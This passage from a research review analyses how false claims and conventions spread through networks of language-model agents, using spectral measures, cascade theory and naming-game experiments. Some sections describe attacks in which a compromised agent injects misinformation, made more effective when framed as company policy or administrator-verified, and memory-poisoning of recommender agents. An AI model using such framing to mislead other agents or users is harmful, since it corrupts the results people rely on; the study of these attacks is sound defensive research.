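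The wording of the error and the software around the agents strongly affected whether the error spread. Attacks that only inserted a false claim mostly failed. When the attacker presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, all runs in LangGraph ended with an infected result, compared with 32% to 52% in CrewAI, depending on the task. Both systems are stars of four agents, so neither the label "star" nor any measure of the undirected graph can explain the difference.

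### The spectral ranking of the six-agent graphs

The five graphs that Yu and colleagues tested differ in more than their number of links. From lowest to highest spectral radius, they are the chain, the binary tree (1.90), the ring, the wheel and the complete network. Ranking them by spectral radius therefore makes the complete network the worst, but on factual questions only the chain did better.

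The spectral radius puts these graphs in the same order as network efficiency does, so it has the same correlations with the damage, averaging −0.07 across the three sets of questions. On factual questions, it orders six of the ten pairs correctly, and three of the four mistakes involve the complete network. The attacker's position can't explain why the complete network did better than the wheel, since the attacker was linked to every honest agent in both.

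A second study also found more spread in another network than in the complete one. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) tested six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on general-knowledge questions, with attacks that introduced unsupported claims. The average cascade size was 2.1 in a ring, 4.8 in a complete network and 5.6 in a "scale-free" network, in which a few hubs have most of the links. The spectral radius correctly ranks the ring lowest, but it wrongly ranks the complete network above the scale-free one, because the complete network has the largest spectral radius of any unweighted graph with six nodes.

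Jamshidi also reports reproduction numbers of 0.86, 1.13 and 1.21 for the three networks. These are averages of the total influence on each agent, not spectral radii. Influence per link fell from at least 0.43 in the ring, where an agent has at most two neighbours, to 0.23 in the complete network, where it has five. This again looks more like shared attention than a fixed exposure per link. But the influence values come from a formula that combines confidence, disagreement and network position, so they are not direct counts of who persuaded whom.

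### When honest neighbours argue back

In the cascade equation, a neighbour that doesn't hold the error contributes a factor of 1 to the product, so it has no effect. An agent with one misinformed neighbour is equally likely to adopt the error whether it also hears from four honest agents or from none. This is a sensible way to model a cold, because contact with healthy people doesn't cure it, but language-model agents read their honest neighbours' arguments alongside the false one.

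The model by Niu, Shu and Zhao is inconsistent about honest neighbours, who outvote mistakes when agents check answers but don't protect anyone when the false claim spreads. If the majority vote also applied to the false claim and each agent had two links, one misinforming neighbour would turn an agent's answer from right to wrong 30% of the time. A misinforming agent would then mislead 0.59 of its two neighbours on average. With 16 links, the rate would be 6%, or 0.96 neighbours in total, and with 30 links it would be 2%, or 0.68 neighbours. Going from 2 links to 30 would therefore barely change the immediate damage, and beyond a certain point adding links would reduce it.

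We can use the first exchange of messages in Yu and colleagues' experiment as a rough test, because only the attacker's immediate neighbours had received its message by then. If we assume that the other honest agents lost no accuracy on factual questions, we can calculate how much each exposed agent lost.

| Network | Honest agents who read the attacker | Agents each of them reads, on average | Points lost per exposed agent |
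|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2 | 11.1 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 11.1 |
| Binary tree | 2 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Wheel | 5 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Complete network | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

The loss was almost proportional to the share of an agent's reading that came from the attacker, whereas independent exposures would give roughly the same loss in every row. The figures are noisy, especially for the chain, where the loss is based on a drop of 2.2 points in the group's average. The pattern also depends on the model. Claude 3 Haiku's exposed agents lost 13 to 17 points in the wheel and the complete network but at most about 9 in the ring and the tree, so honest neighbours gave them no visible protection. For a model that is so easy to mislead, independent exposures may be the better approximation.

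Honest neighbours could also talk an agent out of a claim it has already adopted. Suppose each honest neighbour does this with probability γ per round, and every agent has *d* links. While the claim is rare, almost all of a holder's neighbours are honest, so the claim grows only if β*d* > δ + γ*d*. It therefore never grows if γ is larger than β, and additional links make the group safer, whereas they still help the claim if β is larger. In networks with unequal degrees, the condition depends on each agent's degree as well as on the spectral radius. A further complication is that agents' responses changed with the number of contacts in the sharing experiments of Baumann and Starnini, which the next section covers.

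*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a measure that accounts for correction by honest contacts. The study used a film recommender in which 100 agents represent users and 50 to 200 represent films. The agents update their memories after each interaction. The researchers compromised a quarter of each type and tracked how many of the remaining agents came to hold planted content, such as a reference to an obscure film genre. The planted content was not always false, but one of the attacks was adapted from *NetSafe*'s misinformation test.

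For users, their measure is

R = [1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*] / [(1 − *a*)*k*γ + *r*]

where *a* is the share of compromised films, *k* is the number of films a user meets per turn, γ is the correction from each honest contact and *r* is any other correction. The numerator is the probability of meeting at least one compromised film. With *a* = 0.25, raising *k* from 1 to 3 increases it from 0.25 to 0.58. If correction doesn't depend on honest contacts, the measure more than doubles. If it depends only on them, the denominator triples and the measure falls by 23%. The same additional links can therefore be harmful or protective, depending on the agents.

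Hu and colleagues chose γ and *r* separately for each attack and agent type to maximize the rank correlations with the outcomes. The correlations were still uneven, and the researchers call the measure an over-simplification. In the misinformation attack, meeting more films per turn led to more long-run contamination among film agents, but users showed no consistent order. The researchers also had to change the task with the number of films, from liking or disliking one film to choosing between two or ranking three, so the additional contacts may not be the only cause of the differences.

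## Sharing cascades among a thousand agents

The models in the last two sections assume either that an agent averages its neighbours' opinions or that each neighbour has a separate chance of passing a claim to it. Baumann and Starnini instead measured how agents react to their neighbours and used the measurements to predict how far a post would travel among 1,000 agents. Their four posts are political opinions, not claims shown to be false: "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

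### The agents and their networks

Every agent ran Mistral 7B, a small open model. The prompt described the agent as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement, and included the post and the number of peers the agent follows who supported it. The agent then answered yes or no to whether it would reshare the post. It saw no arguments or names, and had no memory of its earlier decisions.

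The researchers used three kinds of network with two-way links, so an agent's degree is the number of accounts it follows. Two are random networks, in which any two agents are equally likely to be linked. Agents average two contacts in the sparse one and five in the denser one. The third is a Barabási–Albert network, built by adding one agent at a time and linking it to three existing agents, with a preference for well-connected ones. Its agents average close to six contacts, but hubs have up to 155, whereas no agent in the random networks has more than 18.

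A randomly chosen fraction of the agents starts by sharing the post. Each of the other agents sees it only if a contact has shared it, and decides whether to share it each time the number of sharers among its contacts rises. An agent that has shared the post never takes it back. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers. Baumann and Starnini use the term "tipping seed" for the starting fraction from which a cascade reaches at least half of the agents.

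### Measuring the response function

Baumann and Starnini write the response function as f(m, k), where *k* is the number of contacts an agent has and *m* is how many of them have shared the post. Its value is the probability that the agent answers yes each time it is asked. They estimated it by sending the model the same prompt 200 times for each pair of *m* and *k* and counting the yes answers, which gives a standard error of at most 0.035. They covered 147 values of *k* between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post.

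Agents almost never shared when two of their ten contacts had shared, but often did when 20 of their 100 contacts had. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once 28–34% of their contacts had shared. This threshold fell to 18–29% for agents with 50 contacts and 8–12% for those with 152.

The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the agent's probability of sharing it was 0.82 for the gun post, 0.23 for the police post, 0.20 for the post about limiting migration and 0.02 for the post about stopping it. For agents with 20 contacts, the four posts had similar effects.

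De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had already found that group size matters. In their groups, every agent saw all the others and chose between two options with no reason to prefer either. The probability of choosing an option was close to ½[1 + tanh(β*x*)], where *x* is the share of agents choosing it minus the share choosing the other, and β measures how strongly the majority influences agents. For most models, β fell as the group grew. Baumann and Starnini regard their result as consistent with this, but the agreement is only partial. Lowering β from 3 to 1 does raise the probability of joining a 20% minority, from 0.03 to 0.23. But the formula always gives a probability of one half when the group is evenly split, whereas the fraction at which the Mistral agents reached that probability kept getting smaller.

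### How repeated exposures combine

An agent may decide several times before a cascade ends, so its final probability of sharing is higher than f(m, k). Suppose that an agent with three contacts shares with probability 0.2 when one of them has shared, 0.5 when two have and 0.9 when all three have. After the first contact shares, the agent has shared with probability 0.2. After the second, the probability that it has refused both times is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it has shared with probability 0.6. After the third, it has shared with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.96. In general,

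F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

The agent in the example behaves as if it had drawn a fixed threshold at the start for how many contacts must share before it does. The threshold is one with probability 0.2, two with probability 0.4, and three with probability 0.36, and with probability 0.04 the agent never shares. The order in which its contacts share therefore doesn't affect the outcome.

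Repetition matters most for hubs. An agent that shares with a probability of 0.05 at each of the first 20 counts has a 64% chance of having shared by the twentieth. This holds because the agents have no memory, so a refusal doesn't affect the next decision. An agent that remembered refusing a post 19 times might well refuse it again.

### From one agent's response to a tipping point

Mean-field theory turns F(m, k) into a predicted cascade size by replacing individual agents with averages. Let ρ be the share of seeds and *q* the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that ends up sharing. That agent is either a seed or one whose other contacts have persuaded it, so

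q = ρ + (1 − ρ) × A(q).

A(q) is the probability that a non-seed agent ends up sharing if each of its other contacts shares with probability *q*. The calculation averages A(q) over the network's degrees, weighting each agent by its number of contacts because a randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to a well-connected agent.

A simple case shows how a tipping point arises. Suppose that every agent has four contacts and shares a post once two of them have. An agent reached through a link has three other contacts. If each shares with probability q, the probability that at least two of them share is A(q) = 3q² − 2q³. If 10% of agents are seeds, the smallest solution of q = 0.10 + 0.90 × A(q) is q = 1/6. An agent with four contacts then has a 13% chance that at least two of them share, so the cascade ends at 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.13, or about 22% of the agents. Once the share of seeds exceeds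 1/9 (about 11%), the only solution is q = 1, and the post reaches everyone.

With the measured responses, the same theory gives these tipping seeds:

| Post | Sparse random network | Denser random network | Barabási–Albert network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 0.214 | 0.102 | 0.061 |
| Stop migration | above 0.30 | 0.211 | 0.133 |
| Defund the police | 0.187 | 0.135 | 0.099 |
| Right to own a gun | 0.016 | 0.058 | 0.044 |

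Even in the easiest case, a large cascade needs about 16 initial sharers out of 1,000, so a single agent would be very unlikely to start one in any of these networks.

### How well the predictions matched

Baumann and Starnini compared the theory with full simulations, in which Mistral made every decision. They ran 100 cascades for each combination of starting share, post and network. Across the four posts, the simulated tipping seeds ranged from 0.059 to 0.206 on the denser random network, very close to the predicted 0.058 to 0.211. On the Barabási–Albert network, they ranged from 0.056 to 0.147, slightly above the predicted 0.044 to 0.133. For the gun post on the sparse network, the simulated value was about 0.03, compared with a predicted 0.016. The researchers attribute the deviations near tipping points to the limited size of the networks, because the theory describes very large ones.

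They also ran simulations that drew each decision at random from the measured probabilities, without calling the model. The full simulations closely matched these, but the police post and, to a lesser extent, the post on limiting migration spread slightly earlier than their measured responses predicted. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible cause is errors in the measured probabilities, because a network close to its tipping point amplifies small errors.

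The good match was partly to be expected, because the agents knew only the post, *m* and *k*, and the researchers had already measured the response to those three things using the same prompt. As they acknowledge, such agents have to behave as measured. The comparison therefore mainly tests the mean-field theory and the accuracy of the measurements. Predictions that left out the number of contacts failed badly, which is a more informative result.

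### No single ranking of the networks

A graph measure has one value for each network, so it ranks the three networks in the same order for every post. Mean degree and spectral radius both rank the Barabási–Albert network first and the sparse random network last. For three of the four posts, the networks tip in this order, from easiest to hardest. But for the gun post, the sparse network tips most easily, so no graph measure can rank the networks correctly for all four posts.

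Watts's cascade condition explains the exception if each degree k is weighted by f(1, k), the probability that one sharer among an agent's k contacts is enough to persuade it. A tiny seed can then spread widely if the weighted sum over all degrees exceeds 1. On the sparse network, the sum is 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. The published probabilities and the degree distribution of a random network imply that agents with two or three contacts contribute about 0.71 of the 0.79. On the denser random network, where such agents are rarer, they contribute about 0.17. Extra links therefore make it harder for the gun post to start spreading, because they leave fewer agents that a single contact can persuade.

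The same calculation implies that f(1, 4) for the gun post is at most about 0.15, while f(1, 3) is 0.82. This abrupt drop between three contacts and four may be due more to how Mistral handles small numbers in a prompt than to anything like social pressure. The researchers didn't test whether the post's unusual effect persists when the wording changes.

The structure label predicts tipping no better than the measures do, since both random networks share a label but their tipping seeds for the post on limiting migration differ by a factor of two. The clearest effect of structure in these results is that all four posts tipped 24% to 40% more easily on the Barabási–Albert network than on the denser random one. Most of this difference probably comes from the hubs, but the Barabási–Albert network also has nearly a fifth more links.

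### What happens when the response ignores degree

To test how much the number of contacts matters, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured curves over all the degrees in a network, so that an agent with two sharers among ten contacts had the same probability of sharing as one with 20 among 100. They then compared the cascade sizes predicted with and without the averaging, for 25 starting proportions of sharers between 0.5% and 30%.

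On the Barabási–Albert network, averaging changed the predicted final share of sharers by 0.17 to 0.38, depending on the post. An error of 0.17 means the prediction was off by 17% of all agents on average. On a regular network, the error was zero because every agent has the same degree. To separate the effect of unequal degrees from that of density, the researchers started with regular networks of seven contacts per agent and moved links towards well-connected agents. The number of agents and links stayed the same, but the error rose from zero to between 0.17 and 0.30.

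Much of the error came from how the researchers averaged the responses, counting each degree once however few agents had it. On the Barabási–Albert network, only 11% of agents have ten or more contacts, but their degrees made up 94% of the average. The averaged response was therefore close to that of a hub, and hubs share when a smaller fraction of their contacts have done so. Using the average, the predicted seed fraction needed for a large cascade was 1% or less, compared with 4% to 13% using the response measured for each degree.

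The paper's supplement also gives the errors for two less lopsided averages. The table shows the mean over the four posts, calculated with mean-field theory.

| How the average weights each degree | Sparse random | Denser random | Barabási–Albert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.099 | 0.071 | 0.249 |
| By the number of agents that have it | 0.064 | 0.101 | 0.106 |
| By the number of links those agents have | 0.055 | 0.080 | 0.094 |

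Using either weighted average cuts the error on the Barabási–Albert network by more than half, leaving it only slightly greater than on the denser random network. Some error always remains, and for the gun post on the Barabási–Albert network it is 0.148 with either average. The link between unequal degrees and larger errors also becomes less reliable. It held in all 16 series of rewired networks with the equal weighting, but in only 11 when each degree was weighted by the number of agents who had it.

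Measuring the response in one large group, as De Marzo and colleagues did, works even worse as a substitute. The researchers applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. When they treated it as a response to the fraction of sharers, they predicted that every network would tip from the smallest seed they tried, 0.5%. When they used the number of sharers instead, they predicted that the post would hardly spread beyond the seeds. These predictions also failed on regular networks, so giving all agents the same degree removes the error only if the response was measured at that degree.

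### Why network statistics cannot supply the correction

It would be convenient to measure one degree-blind response and correct the prediction with a factor computed from the network. Baumann and Starnini derived the error to see whether this is possible. If the error is small, it is approximately

Σ W(m, k) × [F(m, k) − F̄(m, k)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of *m* and *k*, and F̄ is the final probability of sharing under the averaged response. The weight W is large for the counts and degrees that the cascade often encounters. It depends on the network, the share of seeds and the averaged response, whereas the difference in brackets depends on how the model reacts to the post at each degree.

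The network therefore doesn't determine even whether averaging overestimates or underestimates a cascade. Averaging made most cascades look too large, but it missed the gun post's large cascade on the sparse network, underestimating its final size by up to half of all agents. A single number for how strongly the response depends on degree doesn't predict the size of the error either. On the denser random network, three posts had almost the same number (0.087 to 0.090), but their errors were 0.037, 0.073 and 0.113.

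The weights also grow near a tipping point. If one additional link to a sharer leads to *g* more on average, the total effect is 1 + g + g² + …, or 1/(1 − g). This doubles an error in the measured response when *g* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *g* is 0.9. The prediction of whether a post spreads widely is therefore the most sensitive to such errors.

Prediction requires both the degree distribution and the agents' response at each degree that occurs in the network. These two inputs were enough for the networks tested, and the theory does not use path length, betweenness or clustering. This success depends on the researchers' choice of random seeds and networks with hardly any clustering. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) extended cascade theory to networks with clustering, but Baumann and Starnini did not test their agents on such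 networks.

The measurements take far fewer queries for small groups, because the number of pairs of *m* and *k* grows with the square of the largest degree. A group of six has 15 pairs, so running 200 queries for each would take 3,000. Agents that read one another's arguments would require more queries, because they respond to more than the number of sharers.

### Do people respond to a number or a fraction?

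Baumann and Starnini call the evidence from human populations mixed. They cite a Skype study in which the fraction of contacts that triggered adoption didn't depend on a user's degree, and Twitter studies in which well-connected users were less likely to share any given message.

In the Skype study, *Local cascades induced global contagion*, Karsai, Iñiguez and colleagues (2016) followed purchases of call credit, a paid service, for 89 months in a network of 510 million registered users. For each buyer, they calculated the fraction of friends who had bought credit earlier. This fraction averaged 0.19, and its distribution was the same for users with few friends and users with many. *Service adoption spreading in online social networks* (Iñiguez, Ruan and colleagues, 2017), a later review by some of the same researchers, concludes that the fraction of friends who have adopted matters, not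 their number.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. A user who bought credit after two of ten friends might have done so after one, or without any. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) point out that field data show each person at only one level of peer adoption, which isn't enough to identify a threshold. The average fraction would also have been the same at every degree if users had bought credit at random times and ignored their friends. Friends' purchases were clearly related, since fewer than 6% of active users ever bought credit, well below the average fraction of 0.19. Similarity between friends could also explain this, although Karsai and colleagues conclude from a comparison with a null model that influence was the main cause.

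Hodas and Lerman (2012), in *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, studied Twitter users who had seen a web link exactly once. Their fitted formula gives a probability of sharing the link of 0.034 for someone who follows ten accounts and 0.006 for someone who follows 100. One sharer is a much smaller fraction of 100 accounts than of ten, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the Skype result, even though it looks like the opposite. When Hodas and Lerman divided the number of exposures by the number of accounts a user followed, the curves for users who followed few and many accounts nearly coincided. The Twitter and Skype results therefore agree better than the description "mixed" suggests, because people on both platforms respond roughly to the fraction of their contacts involved.

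Mistral agents with more contacts needed a smaller fraction of them, so the agents did not follow a fraction rule. The Twitter curves differ slightly in the same direction, which Hodas and Lerman attribute to well-connected users being generally more active.

The reason degree matters on Twitter doesn't apply to these agents. People who follow many accounts miss most of what those accounts post. Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf (2014), in *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions*, found that the probability of retweeting an incoming message was nearly constant up to about 30 messages an hour and then fell sharply. Users who received more messages also needed more exposures before adopting a new hashtag or link-shortening service. In the experiment by Baumann and Starnini, the prompt gave each agent the exact count in one sentence, so no agent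 could miss it because of a busy feed. An agent that reads only the newest part of a long feed might behave more like a Twitter user.

Content shifts people's thresholds too. Lazzaro and colleagues asked 399 people, with real money at stake, whether they would adopt a product if anywhere from none to all of their four peers had. When people knew the odds of a good result, those willing to adopt required an average of 0.30 peers to have adopted an attractive product and 1.83 for a less attractive one. This is the closest human counterpart to measuring f(m, k), but because everyone had four peers, the experiment can't show whether people respond to the number of peers who have adopted or to the fraction.

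### One model, four posts and no memory

These results come from a single language model and a single prompt, which told agents to maximize engagement and described sharing as support. Models differ widely in how easily a peer sways them. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven open models reconsider a judgement after reading a peer's opposing answer and explanation. On a sarcasm-detection task, susceptibility, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.28 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.89 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Size did not reliably predict influence, so a small Mistral model's response is a poor guide to how other models, larger or smaller, would respond.

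The four posts also leave out the features that might set misinformation apart. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured response functions for claims about the next day's temperature in Boston, mostly with a small Qwen model. Agents needed more endorsing peers to accept less plausible claims. For a plausible claim, they needed three endorsements from expert peers but about nine from unreliable ones. In the network simulations, however, Banerjee and Moghaddas rescaled each agent's count of believing neighbours to a number out of ten, so an agent with two believers among four neighbours got the same prompt as one with five among ten. This assumes the fraction rule that failed for Baumann and Starnini.

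A count of sharers also treats true and false posts alike. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents, mostly 32 to a group, as they discussed mathematics problems and political statements. Each message gave a reason for the sender's view. A model of social pressure fitted to these discussions predicted opinions on types of network not used in the fitting. On the mathematics problems, agents with the correct answer influenced others more than agents with a wrong one. If the same is true of factual claims, three contacts who share a falsehood would persuade an agent less often than three who share the truth, and f(m, k) would have to be measured separately for true and false posts.

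## Committed minorities at hubs and at low-degree nodes

Baumann and Starnini picked their initial sharers at random, so their study doesn't show how much a sharer's starting position matters in a large network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, tested the effect of position by placing committed agents at hubs, at random nodes or at low-degree nodes. They measured how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention about which word to use. This is not a study of misinformation, because a convention is neither true nor false.

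A committed minority resembles a source that keeps repeating a false claim, because its members give everyone they meet the same message and never change their minds. The main difference is that an agent is right to adopt the minority's word once enough others use it, but repetition doesn't make a false claim true. The committed agents also give no arguments. The results are therefore better evidence of where a persistent source has the most influence than of how many sources a falsehood needs to spread.

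### The naming game

The agents play the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. Each game has four steps:

1. The program picks a link at random, and the two agents it connects play each other.
2. Each agent chooses one of two words, based on its memory of its last five games.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the two words and the result to its memory and forgets its oldest game.

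No agent is rewarded for population-wide agreement, but populations usually reach it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 live language-model agents play the game. In the case they examined most closely, an agent whose first game succeeded kept the same word 99.4% of the time, and one whose first game failed switched words 97.3% of the time.

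Suppose that everyone says "tall", except for some committed agents who always say "short". The chance that an agent met at least two committed agents in its last five games is about 2% if 5% of its partners are committed, and 18% if 16% are. Any agent that switches to "short" then exposes others to it, so a modest increase in the committed share can overturn the convention.

### Four policies and four networks

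Passaro and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents, too many to query a language model for every move. They instead used policies that Flint, Aiello and colleagues had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 for *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). A policy gives the probability that an agent chooses each word, for every memory the agent could have. A game can go four ways, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories of up to five games. Flint and colleagues described each memory in a prompt and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the two words. Simulations based on these policies closely matched ones with live models.

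All agents in a population followed the same policy. The eleven word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "young" and "old", came from a benchmark for social stereotypes. The researchers used four kinds of network:

| Network | Mean degree with 10,000 agents | Spread of degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Random regular | 4 | Every agent has four links |
| Nearly even | 4.76 | At least four, rarely many more |
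| Uneven | 8.64 | From 4 to 100 |
| Complete | 9,999 | Every agent has a link to every other |

In the uneven network, the share of agents with degree *k* is proportional to *k*^−2.5, so about six times as many agents have 20 links as have 40. In the nearly even network, the exponent is −5 and the ratio is 32. Apart from these constraints on degree, the links in the first three networks are random.

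### The same minority in different positions

The researchers ran the tests with committed agents in populations of 10,000. Every ordinary agent began with a memory of five successful games with the established word. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The researchers tested four models on eleven word pairs, with each word in a pair serving in turn as the established one, which gives 88 values for each placement of the committed agents.

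| Network | Position of committed agents | Median critical mass | Approximate share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | Hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| Uneven | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Uneven | Low-degree nodes | 34.9% | 17% |
| Nearly even | Hubs | 6.4% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Low-degree nodes | 15.4% | 13% |

On the uneven network, a minority at the hubs needed about a sixth as many agents to overturn a convention as one at random nodes, and a thirteenth as many as one at low-degree nodes. Apart from ties, the order was the same in every condition on both networks. Most ties involved Llama agents, among which 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn some conventions from any position. In the six-agent star, too, an attacker at the hub misled more agents than one on a leaf.

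The last column is not in the paper but follows from the degree distributions. It gives the committed agents' share of link ends, which is the sum of their degrees divided by the sum of all degrees. This share is also the chance that a random link from an ordinary agent leads to a committed one. On the uneven network, the 2.6% of agents with the highest degrees have about as many link ends as the 35% with the lowest. Measured as a share of link ends, the median critical mass hardly depends on the committed agents' position in the degree ranking.

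This suggests that hubs are effective mainly because they play more games. However, medians over 88 conditions can hide differences between individual conventions. For one convention in the pair "wife" and "husband", QwQ agents had critical masses of 7.0% at hubs, 21.8% at random nodes and 39.0% at low-degree nodes. These correspond to about 29%, 22% and 19% of link ends. Counting link ends reduces a nearly sixfold difference to a 1.5-fold one and reverses its direction.

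The experiment can't show that degree predicts better than other kinds of centrality. In randomly linked networks like these, agents with many links also tend to have high betweenness and eigenvector centrality. A network in which a low-degree agent connects two large groups would separate the measures, but Passaro and colleagues did not test one.

Position also matters little for some conventions. With three of the word pairs, QwQ agents kept one of the two words until at least 97.7% of the population was committed to the other, even when the committed agents included all the best-connected ones. In the opposite direction, a committed minority of 0.3% was enough for the pair "young" and "old" on a complete network. Llama agents abandoned two established words without any committed agents. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a model of large,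 fully mixed populations of DeepSeek agents. A committed minority of 3% could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%.

### The weaker effect of network type

The researchers also compared the four networks with the committed agents at random positions. They call a word "strong" if a population on the complete network tends to settle on it when all memories start empty, and the alternative "weak". The strong word was usually harder to overturn. These are some of the median critical masses over the word pairs:

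| Model and established word | Random regular | Nearly even | Uneven | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o, weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B, weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| QwQ-32B, strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |

The random regular network was predicted to be the easiest to overturn, followed by the nearly even, uneven and complete networks. This is also their order by mean degree, density and spectral radius, so the comparison can't separate these measures. The prediction held in five of the eight combinations of model and direction: both directions for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and the weak word for QwQ. The networks showed no consistent trend with QwQ's strong word, did not differ significantly with Llama's weak word, and followed the reverse order with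 Llama's strong word.

The rankings for Phi-4 and Llama were opposite, so again no single graph measure can fit both. The choice of network also has a smaller effect than position. Excluding Llama's tiny values for weak words, median critical masses differ between networks by at most a factor of about 3.3, which occurs for QwQ's weak words.

Where the prediction held, additional links protected the convention, as they do against a threshold cascade, whereas they would help a simple contagion spread. Chance may explain part of this effect. If 16% of agents are committed and each agent has four neighbours, about 12% of ordinary agents will by chance have two or more committed neighbours and keep meeting them. In a complete network, by contrast, committed agents make up 16% of everyone's possible partners. In earlier work on the classical naming game, without language models, Zhang and Lim (2013)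 found that the tipping point shifts in sparse networks (*Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*).

### Reshuffling the links

Passaro and colleagues tested which effects degree alone can produce by running a control that redrew all links before every game. Each agent kept its degree, so hubs still played more often, but no agent had lasting neighbours. An effect that disappears in this control therefore requires lasting neighbourhoods.

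One effect that survived was that hubs reached agreement sooner when all memories started empty. On the uneven network, agents with 36 to 100 links typically took about two thirds as long to reach a given success rate as agents with four or five links. By then, the hubs had played about 8.4 times as many games. Reshuffling hardly changed the hubs' lead at a success rate of 80%, so the number of games explains it.

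Keeping the same neighbours did help earlier on. With reshuffled links, low-degree agents took 15% longer to reach a 60% success rate, while hubs took 4% longer. An agent with four fixed partners can soon agree with them, even while the rest of the population is divided. These local agreements later slow consensus, because different neighbourhoods may settle on different words. In 31 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, populations reached consensus faster with reshuffled links. The median time saved was 14%, but it was 45% in the ten slowest cases.

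With the words "young" and "old", populations of 1,000 or more Llama agents always reached consensus on the random regular and nearly even networks, almost never on the uneven network, and never on the complete network. When the researchers reshuffled the links, the populations stopped reaching consensus on the random regular and nearly even networks too, although the degrees were unchanged. For this word pair, a graph measure based only on degree would therefore not explain why the populations agreed.

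Passaro and colleagues do not report this control for committed minorities, but part of the answer can be worked out. If every agent has four links and the program reshuffles them before each game, any two agents are equally likely to meet, just as in a complete network. The difference between a complete network and one with four fixed links per agent must therefore come from agents keeping the same neighbours. This applies to Phi-4's strong words, with median critical masses of 12.8% and 28.8%, and to Llama, for which the order of the two networks is reversed.

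The same reasoning applies to the choice of convention. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair in which every run reached consensus, most runs on every network settled on the same word. Both exceptions were with GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents, every run on the complete network settled on "she", but 95% of runs on the random regular network settled on "he".

### People playing the same game

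Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, found a larger effect of network type among people. Their main results cover 480 participants in 13 groups of 24, 48 or 96. Each pair of players saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning 50 cents if the names matched and losing 25 if they did not. Four groups played on a ring in which everyone was linked to the two nearest people on each side, three on a random network with four links per person, and six on a complete network. Games lasted an average of 25 to 40 rounds, depending on group size.

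Only the groups on complete networks reached a global convention. On average, 96% of people there used the most popular name, compared with 30% on the rings and 33% on the random networks. The rings and random networks had the same density but very different clustering, so the number of links probably mattered more than clustering in this experiment.

Passaro and colleagues' agents usually reached consensus with four links each, but QwQ agents took up to 12 times as long as on the complete network. The agents also had only two words to choose from and up to 100,000 rounds, whereas most people in the experiment could type any name. The groups of people on sparse networks might therefore have agreed eventually.

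The main evidence for a critical mass among people comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people for ten groups of 20 to 30, all on complete networks. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began to enter a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, at least 72% were. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

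The researchers warn that 25% is not a universal value. Among agents on complete networks, the median critical mass ranged from 0.2% to 43.5%, depending on the model and whether the established word was strong or weak. In experiments with live models, Flint Ashery and colleagues found values from 2% to 67%.

*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes simulations in which people choose the name they have seen most often in recent games. The critical mass was about 24% with a memory of 12 games, which fitted the participants' behaviour well, and about 40% with a memory of 100 games. In sparse networks, the critical mass fell slightly but stayed above 20%, even when each person had only ten neighbours. The changes found for GPT-4o and Phi-4 were in the same direction, but Phi-4's was much larger.

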